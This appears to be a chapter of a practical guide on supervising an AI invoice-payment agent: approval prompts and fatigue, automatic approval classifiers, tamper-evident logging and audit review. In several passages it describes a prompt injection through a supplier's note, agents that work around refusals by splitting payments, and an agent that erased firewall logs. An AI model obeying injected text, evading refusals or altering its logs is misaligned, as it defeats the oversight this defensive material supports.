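The agent can pay only the account on file, so it can pay a new account only after a clerk has added a supplier or changed a supplier's bank details. A person releases every payment but could easily miss one unfamiliar account number in a batch of up to 20. The payment system should keep a payment to a new account out of the batch until someone has called the supplier to confirm the account. They should use a phone number the firm already had, because a fraudster who puts a false bank account on an invoice can also put a false phone number on it.

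A rough calculation shows why the new account deserves this call and the old one does not:

value of a check = *p* × *L* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* is the chance that the check catches it. Suppose that one new account in 200 belongs to a fraudster, the payment is €2,000, and a phone call exposes nine frauds in ten. The call saves €9 on average, while ten minutes of a clerk's time costs perhaps €5. For an account the firm has paid before, if the chance of fraud is one in 10,000, the same call saves 18 cents on average.

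Software practitioners make similar distinctions. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Reversibility can matter more than the type of action, since deleting a backed-up file does much less harm than an irreversible change to system settings.

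### What people do with approval prompts

The value of an approval depends heavily on *c*, and *c* can be low. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Careful code review does not make up for approving actions without close review, because an action such as deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code.

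Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts without close review. The answers are self-reported, and some harmless actions don't need close review, but 21% often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without it.

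Repetition is part of the problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

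The 105 cases show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people tend to publish disasters and nobody files a report when an approval prompt prevents one.

### The 93% approval rate

People discussing approval fatigue often mention that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives it in a single sentence and doesn't break it down by type of request. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

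A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, while a reviewer who catches only one dangerous request in seven approves about 99.9%. Because these rates are so close, the important measure is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing what the study was about, and during each session the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

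The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automatic alternative. The low stakes do not explain the decline, though, because they were the same at the start of a session as at the end. Fatigue might explain it, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

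The clerk at the invoice firm could get 50 approval prompts before lunch. Handling one invoice takes about six tool calls, from reading the message to writing to the supplier. If the agent asked for approval before each call, 20 invoices would produce about 120 prompts, and the clerk would reach the fiftieth during the ninth invoice. The clerk would then be less likely to notice a false bank account on the fifteenth invoice.

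### Approving less and interrupting more

Developers who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts usage data for Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users let more than 40% run that way. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

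One explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong, while new users have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) plays down the difference, noting that experienced users did not intervene much more often. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may have come from users finding the setting they preferred.

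Interrupting an agent works well in programming because a developer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It would also work for the invoice agent's drafts, which can be corrected or discarded. It is a poor safeguard against paying a fraudster, because a clerk who notices after the payment is released can only ask the bank to recover the money.

### Fewer prompts

A sandbox can reduce approval prompts by letting an agent work within set boundaries and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. But the boundaries are often too strict or too loose. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it unprotected. When a command fails in the sandbox, many harnesses offer to run it again outside, and after enough of these requests some users turn the sandbox off.

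The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the agent does not need approval for each change. The agent still needs approval to read sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions for users. In another 11 tasks, where the researchers hid a harmful side effect, the agents noticed and undid it in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

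The invoice firm's payment system similarly holds each prepared payment until a clerk releases it, so the agent can prepare ordinary payments without asking. Emails go out immediately unless the firm adds a similar hold.

### Prompts that show the effect

A clerk can judge a request better if the prompt shows what the action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse if the prompt shows only the next step.

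They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
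| The same information, arranged around a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the example, the statement of the effect showed the user that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging that information around the effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, this arrangement was estimated to reduce unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

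Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which would keep reviewers alert, so a clerk who sees one false account a year might do much worse with the same prompt. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, so they suit a firm that rarely asks for approval. Software also has to work out an action's effect before it can display it. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of violations, and a prompt based on it would not have warned about the rest.

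When a payment would go to a new bank account, the approval prompt could show the old and new account numbers, the date of the change and the clerk who entered it. The approval should cover only that payment, and the payment system should require a new approval if the amount or the account changes afterwards.

The firm also has to decide what a refusal means. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If a clerk refuses a payment to a new account, the payment system should block the agent from paying that invoice at all, so that it cannot try again with a smaller amount.

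### Standing approvals

When a user clicks "don't ask again", they give a standing approval, which covers a whole class of future requests. Many standing approvals are far too broad. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule for commands. Many of the rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything.

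Rules also don't help much if people can't commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

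The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who set them blocked a smaller share of overreaching actions than those who approved each action, a difference of 20.1 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The three set-ups differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say exactly why the rules did worse.

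A narrow standing approval avoids both problems. Once a clerk has confirmed a supplier's new account, the firm could allow payments of up to €2,000 to that account until the supplier's contract ends. The approval would end early if anyone changed the bank details. A general "don't ask again" for new accounts would also allow payments to a fraudster's account.

The firm should set such approvals deliberately. Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from repeated approvals, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or rushed.

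### A second approver

For the riskiest actions, the firm can require approval from two people, as companies have long done for purchases. But two reviewers who don't look closely can still miss most dangerous requests. If each caught 13.6% of them, as in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. The second reviewer might also check less carefully after seeing that a colleague had approved.

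Giving each person a different job should work better. One clerk could phone the supplier and write down the account number, and another could compare it with the number in the payment system without seeing the invoice.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that both the agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Unlike people, agents do not get tired, but agents that run on the same model and read the same false invoice may well make the same mistake.

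### Automatic approval

An automatic classifier goes further and takes over most of the approving. Anthropic began making its version, auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. As Anthropic describes the design, it works in four steps:

1. Actions that only read or search, and edits within the project's folder, go ahead without a check.
2. For anything else, a model gives a quick yes or no, and blocks if in doubt.
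3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence whether the classifier approves an action, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it directly.

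The classifier's second look in step 3 lowered false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, but raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

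Independent tests gave much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic approval in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Test | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
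| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code, independent test | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, independent test | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, independent test | 80% | 31% |

*Anthropic's own figures and those of Yang, Zhou and colleagues.*

The independent test deliberately used vague requests. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approved the deletion. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the classifiers had no stated rule to check those actions against.

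When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the miss rates for the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the classifiers blocked only 2% to 3% of legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated. A firm may therefore gain more from writing down its limits than from buying a better classifier. However, these rules came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete, while a firm's own rules may not be.

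It is unclear whether a classifier does better than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. In the study by Yan, people who approved each action blocked slightly more overreach than the model did. But those people made only 18 decisions, about everyday actions such as purchases and messages, while Anthropic's testers reviewed long runs of technical commands. People may be the better reviewers when the questions are few and easy to understand. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

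The invoice firm should therefore keep requiring a person's approval for first payments to new accounts. A classifier that never saw the invoice could not tell whether the amount was right, and even a miss rate of 8% would be high for money the firm may not recover. A classifier could be useful for the agent's emails, which now go out with no check on their content. If the firm told it that a reply may discuss only the recipient's own invoices, it might catch a message that mentioned a competitor's prices. With 20 replies a day and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would hold back a harmless reply about once every 12 working days.

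## Recording what the agent did

A firm can explain why the invoice agent paid a bill three months ago only if it stored enough detail at the time. If the log shows only that the agent called the payment tool, nobody can work out the amount, the account or whether a person approved the payment. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, argue that an investigator should be able to determine from an agent's traces what it saw, which decisions it followed, what authority it used and which outside component influenced the outcome. Without these details, the firm may be unable to tell a prompt injection from a mistake by the agent, and the two need different responses.

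### What one record contains

OpenAI lists the minimum to record: who started the task, which agent ran, the relevant context and policy, the tool action and its destination, any approvals and refusals, the result and its effect, and a link to the firm's other security records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields. It separates the action the model proposed from the action the software carried out, so that a reviewer can see whether the two differ.

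Suppose a courier company has changed its bank account and sends an invoice for €1,600. The amount is under the €2,000 cap, but a clerk has to approve the first payment to a new account. The firm's record could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:14 |
| Started by | Message 5521 to the invoice mailbox; the accounts manager answers for the agent |
| Agent | Invoice agent, with the versions of its model, harness and tools |
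| Task | Handle the courier's invoice C-118 |
| Material read | Message 5521 and its attachment, supplier record 307, contract terms, past payments |
| Tool and arguments | Prepare payment: supplier 307, invoice C-118, €1,600 |
| Destination | Payment system; the courier's new account, ending 4402 |
| Permission | Amount, daily number, invoice number and account all within limits; reference number of the credential |
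| Approval | Required, because this is the first payment to the account; clerk A phoned the courier and approved at 11:05 |
| Result | Payment 90417 prepared and held |
| Effect | Clerk B released the payment at 16:00, and €1,600 left the firm's account |
| Linked records | Payment system entry 90417, the bank's transaction number, the mail system's message number |

The table combines several entries into one. At 09:14 the payment was still waiting for approval, so the approval and the release should follow as new entries with the same payment number. Nobody should edit the first entry.

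The agent begins work whenever a message arrives, so no person started this task. The record therefore names both the message and the manager responsible for the agent. When a payment needs no approval, the approval field still needs an explicit value, because a blank could also mean that a clerk forgot or that the software failed to store the value.

The linked records matter because they come from systems the harness does not control. If someone altered the harness's log to show €160, the payment system would still show €1,600. OpenAI adds that a gateway's records show what the agent attempted and with what authority, the harness's records help explain the purpose, and the machine's own records show what state it was in.

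It is less clear whether to store the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, because it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Li and colleagues, however, want a trace of the agent's decisions. An ordered list of the documents the agent read before it paid would give an investigator much of what Li and colleagues ask for. It is also firmer evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may not match what influenced the agent.

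### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must support before a reviewer can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action under review, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is the guarantee that nobody has altered the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

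| Dimension | What the reviewer must establish | How Nian and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Action coverage; record fidelity |
| Lifecycle coverage | What came before and after, including retries, approvals and handoffs | Share of phases recorded; amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules the record can settle; delay before it can settle a violation |
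| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is still as the software wrote it | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify it |

The two measures of action recoverability are simple ratios:

action coverage = relevant actions that appear in the record ÷ all relevant actions

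record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (fields kept ÷ fields needed)

Suppose the agent handles an invoice with six tool calls, but the log contains only five because nobody set up logging for outgoing mail. Action coverage is 5/6, or 83%. If a reviewer needs eight fields for each action, and four of the logged entries have all eight while the fifth has only four, record fidelity is (4 × 1 + 0.5) / 5, or 90%.

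A log with 90% fidelity may still lack the amount and account for a payment. The firm would do better to insist on complete records for payments and emails than to aim for a high average. Nian and colleagues leave the acceptable thresholds to each organisation and offer no evidence on where to set them.

Action coverage is also hard to measure from the log alone, because a log contains no trace of the actions it missed. The firm needs a second count to compare with the log. For example, if the payment system lists 20 payments by the agent on one day and the harness's log lists 19, the log is missing one. Even a well-protected log can miss actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events reach it.

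Lifecycle coverage means recording what happens around an action, such as a refused request. Suppose the payment system refuses the agent's request to pay the packaging supplier €4,200, and the agent then enters three smaller payments under altered invoice numbers. If the log keeps only successful calls, a reviewer sees three ordinary payments. If it also keeps the refusal, the reviewer can spot the workaround much more easily.

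The share of phases recorded can mislead in the same way as average fidelity. A log that covers 90% of an agent's phases might be missing one step or a thousand, so the second measure adds up the missing activity. An absent phase is also ambiguous. If a log shows no approval, for example, the approval may never have happened, or the software may not have recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

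Responsibility is easy to trace for the invoice agent because it is not allowed to pass work to other agents. In a longer chain, one agent may hand a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. If the log names only the second agent, a reviewer can identify the immediate cause but not who asked for the work or who chose the add-on.

Nian and colleagues argue that all five dimensions are necessary, because each can fail while the other four hold. They have no formal proof that five are enough. None of the earlier systems and frameworks they reviewed covered all five, and only two protected their records against tampering.

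### Rules that the record cannot settle

A log can be very large and still leave a reviewer unable to say whether the agent followed a rule. For any rule, Nian and colleagues allow three findings: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record cannot settle the matter. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let *R* be all the fields that the relevant entries contain between them. The result is:

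if some field is in *F* but not in *R*, the rule is undecidable

Suppose a firm decides that mail to outsiders needs prior approval. To check this, a reviewer needs four fields:

*F* = {recipient, time of sending, approval, time of approval}

The firm's mail log has four fields too, but they are different ones:

*R* = {recipient, time of sending, text, delivery status}

The log does not record each email's approval or when it was given. If the agent sends 20 replies a day for 250 working days, the log will contain 5,000 emails after a year, and the reviewer will not be able to tell whether any given one was approved. Storing the attachments or another year of mail would not help. The reviewer could check all 5,000 if the software recorded the approval and its time in two additional fields before sending each email.

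Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define a decidable rule. The definition is also slightly too strict. If the agent wrote only to colleagues on a particular day, the reviewer can tell from the recipients alone that it did not break the rule. But the result matters in practice, because if nobody recorded the approvals and they left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover them.

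The invoice firm should therefore list the fields each rule needs before the agent starts work.

| Rule | Fields needed to check it |
|---|---|
| Payments of up to €2,000 | Amount |
| No more than 20 payments a day | Time, and which agent made the request |
| One payment per invoice number | Invoice number |
| Payment only to the account on file | Account paid, and the account on file at that moment |
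| Approval for the first payment to a new account | Earlier payments to the account, approver, time of approval |
| Replies discuss only the recipient's own invoices | Recipient and full text |

The fourth rule is easy to get wrong. The record has to include the account number that was on file when the agent paid. If the courier changes banks again in January, a reviewer who compares November's payment with January's database will find a mismatch, even though the payment matched the account on file in November.

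Software can check every rule except the last by comparing fields. For the last rule, a person or a model has to read the message and judge whether it reveals another supplier's prices. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that software can check mechanically, and they describe rules about meaning as an open problem.

### Protecting the record from changes

A complete record is worth little if the agent, or someone who has taken it over, can edit it, like the update agent that cleaned up the firewall logs in the six agencies' scenario. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of integrity:

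| Level | Protection | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic check ties them together |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the link to the next |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can verify entries without trusting the system that wrote them |

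A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the amount in entry 500 from €1,600 to €160, the hash of entry 500 no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.

A forger with full access to the log could recompute the hashes in entry 501 and every later entry, but the forgery would be detectable if someone else held a copy of a later hash. The invoice firm could have its log server send the day's last hash to its outside accountant each evening. If anyone later rewrote that day's entries, the final hash would no longer match the accountant's copy.

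At level 3, the software also signs the entries with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The secret key must be stored where the agent and its harness cannot read it, or an intruder could use it to sign false entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that no such scheme can guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log. The protection covers only entries written before the break-in. A signature added to an old log cannot show whether anyone altered the log before it was signed.

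In tests on simulated agent work, their recorder detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different versions of the log, and it raised no false alarms. The full version also publishes a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the evidence. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough.

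That would suit the invoice firm. The harness should have permission to add log entries but not to change or delete them, and the agent should have no tool that can reach the log. The harness should write one entry before each call and another when the result arrives, so that a crash in between still leaves a partial record. The firm also has to decide what the agent may do when the log server is down. The agent could reasonably keep reading invoices, but it should stop preparing payments.

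### What recording costs

Recording every call takes very little time. Nian and colleagues report measurements of Aegis, a program from the same research group that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the organisation's rules, and writes a signed and hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to produce its next output. At 120 calls a day, the invoice agent would be delayed by a total of about one second per day.

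Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, but wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate it would interrupt the invoice agent once or twice a day, which would bother the clerks far more than the lost second. A firm that only wants records can avoid these interruptions by logging calls without blocking them.

The Flight Recorder is faster still, adding about 48 microseconds per event, partly because it writes to a local log instead of sending each call to a separate checking service. It adds 512 bytes of storage per event. The invoice agent makes 120 calls a day, or 30,000 a year, which would add about 15 megabytes. The original emails and attachments would take up much more space, but the firm keeps most of those anyway.

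The layout of the records affects their value more than their size does. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the same events by field and by plain text. When they searched for safety-check decisions, all the results from the field search were relevant, compared with 1.3% of those from the text search. When they searched for handoffs between agents, 7.7% of the results from the text search were relevant.

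Nian and colleagues also offer two weaker kinds of evidence. They scanned six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws and got 617 findings, 64% of them in tool functions that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan did not examine the records themselves. Some of the 617 findings may also be false alarms, since a later version of the same scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, and an automatic check classed 615 of those as probably false.

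The other experiment tested a way to identify which agent wrote each passage of a final document when the log is missing. The method plants faint statistical signals in each agent's text, using a different secret key for each agent, so that someone with the keys can infer who wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a test that stripped out all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, although the other methods tested reached at most 4.2%.

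This kind of recovery would not help the invoice firm much. It identifies who wrote a text, so it cannot restore a lost payment record or show whether a clerk gave approval. It also works only if someone planted the signals in advance, and a firm that rents its model would probably need the provider's help to plant them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not yet fully audited a working system.

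### Secrets, personal data and retention

A detailed log is a valuable target for attackers. Li and colleagues list access tokens leaked in logs as a common weakness of deployed agents. An intruder who found the payment credential in the invoice firm's log could use it without going through the agent. The log should contain a reference number for the credential, not the credential itself, and the software should remove passwords and tokens from tool results before storing them.

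Logs that include full copies of invoices also preserve any instructions an attacker injected into the small print. Li and colleagues warn that such text can stay in long-term storage and influence later sessions. The firm should therefore not let the invoice agent use its old logs as a source of information.

Logging personal data requires a compromise. An invoice from a self-employed cleaner may include a home address and private bank details, and under data protection law firms should keep no more of this than they need. OpenAI advises storing the references and decisions that a reviewer needs while minimising the content. For most calls, the invoice firm could store the message number and a hash of the attachment. The hash can confirm that a document is the original, but it can't recover the contents if a clerk deletes the email, so the firm has to keep the originals for as long as it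 keeps the log.

The Flight Recorder keeps only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool, in the protected log, and stores the full content elsewhere in encrypted form. Each event has its own key, so an auditor looking into three payments can receive only the keys to those three. Because the chain covers only the hashes, the firm could also delete old content without breaking the chain.

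How long to keep the records depends mainly on how late a problem can surface. A supplier might notice a duplicate payment only when it closes its books at the end of the year. For the invoice firm, 18 months would cover a full financial year and the audit that follows, and the log entries would take up roughly 23 megabytes. Accounting law may require the firm to keep the invoices and payment records for longer.

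The firm needs more than a written retention policy. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems. The firm can check its own coverage by asking someone to retrieve the complete record of a payment from five months ago.

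### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the user's monitoring of its operation. For certain biometric identification systems, the article lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not specify which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* confirms. A company's log could therefore satisfy the article but lack a field that the company's own rules depend on.

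Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. A firm that builds a high-risk agent for its own use may have both duties.

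None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
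| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Guides from before the amendment may still give the date as 2 August 2026. *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* (European Outdoor Group, 2026) lists employment among the areas in the first group, so an agent that screens job applicants could be covered. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably would not be, and the invoice firm would keep its records for its own protection.

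Companies that make regulated products may have fewer duties under the amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex), which allows limits on Articles 12 and 19 where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. The provision does not extend to Article 26, so companies that use such products would still have to keep the logs they control.

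### The lack of a common format

No format for agents' records has become standard. The closest widely used candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the traces that software produces while it runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it serves operators who want to find faults in their own systems but falls short in a dispute, because it assumes that the operator can alter the logs and that the same party produces and reads them. A firm that already collects OpenTelemetry traces can build on them, but it should check that they include approvals and refusals, and should copy them to storage that the agent cannot change.

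A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, defines a hash-chained audit format specifically for agents. The format has not been evaluated yet, and it offers no way to disclose single events while keeping the rest private. European standards could eventually fill part of the gap, but the European Parliament reports that by October 2026 only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

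Without a shared log format, a firm that uses agents from two vendors may have to translate one log into the other's fields before it can follow a payment through both. Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure form, the Auditability Card, that a buyer could use in the meantime. The form covers which actions a system records, which phases the records cover, which rules someone can check from them, how far back responsibility can be traced, what protects the entries, and what happens when logs are missing. A buyer can test the answers by asking the vendor for the complete record of one refused payment.

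## Carrying out the periodic review

A log prevents no losses until somebody reads it and acts on what it contains. For the invoice agent, the firm can organise that work in eight steps:

1. Compare the list of approved agents with the agents actually running.
2. Check that the records are complete.
3. Run fixed rules over every recorded action.
4. Examine every high-impact action.
5. Read a random sample of the rest.
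6. Compare the agent's account of its work with the records of the systems it used.
7. Decide what each finding means and how to respond.
8. Change the agent's permissions where the findings call for it.

The second step has to come before the third, because a rule check cannot flag a payment that is missing from the log. At 20 invoices a day, a weekly review covers 100 invoices and about 600 tool calls. Software can do most of the first three steps in minutes, so the reviewer can focus on the steps that need judgement.

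### Who should review

The reviewer should be someone who neither runs the invoice agent nor releases its payments, such as a colleague in IT or the firm's outside accountant. The accounts manager is responsible for the agent and knows what a normal invoice looks like. However, the manager also chose the agent's permissions and wants payments to go out on time, and both are reasons to accept a doubtful payment as normal. The manager can explain unusual cases, but the reviewer should decide when to close them.

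*AU-6*, a rule for computer systems at Tarleton State University in Texas, divides the work similarly. A system's custodians review its logs and report suspicious activity to the system's owner, the chief information security officer, or both. Reporting to the officer is useful when a finding concerns one of the owner's decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access.

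In a large company, no single person can answer for everything a review covers. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) suggests naming separate owners for the agent's identity, authorisation, the enforcement of its limits and the logging of its actions.

Reviewers need permission to read the log but not to change it. Even read access can expose sensitive data, since the invoice agent's log contains bank details and suppliers' prices. *生成 AI および AI エージェントを安全に活用するための手引書* (2026), a Japanese handbook on using generative AI and AI agents safely, warns that firms must control who can read such logs and that some departments may be unable to see them. Participants in a training programme at Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) wrote the handbook, which gives their views, not the agency's.

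### Checking the agents and the records

The six agencies advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not on it. The invoice firm can start by listing the credentials that its mail, payment and database systems accepted during the week, then check that each belongs to a person or an approved agent. This might reveal a test copy of the invoice agent that nobody switched off after the trial. The firm also needs to decide whether to keep any approved agent that has not run for months, because its credentials may still work.

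The reviewer then compares each agent's current permissions with the ones the firm approved. The agencies recommend logging every change of identity or privilege and auditing these changes regularly for drift, impersonation and misconfiguration. The comparison would show, for example, a payment cap that someone raised to €5,000 for one urgent bill and forgot to lower.

To check that the records are complete, the reviewer compares the number of payments in the log with the payment system's count, and each day's last hash with the accountant's copy. If a payment is missing from the log, the reviewer should find it before continuing. An unexplained gap is a finding even if every action in the remaining records looks proper.

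### Fixed rules and high-impact actions

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time and takes almost no computation, so the firm can apply it to every action. For the invoice agent, software can apply fixed rules to amounts, daily numbers, invoice numbers, accounts and approvals. Some of these checks repeat limits that the payment system already enforces, but they are still worth running because a violation in the log would mean that the enforcement had failed.

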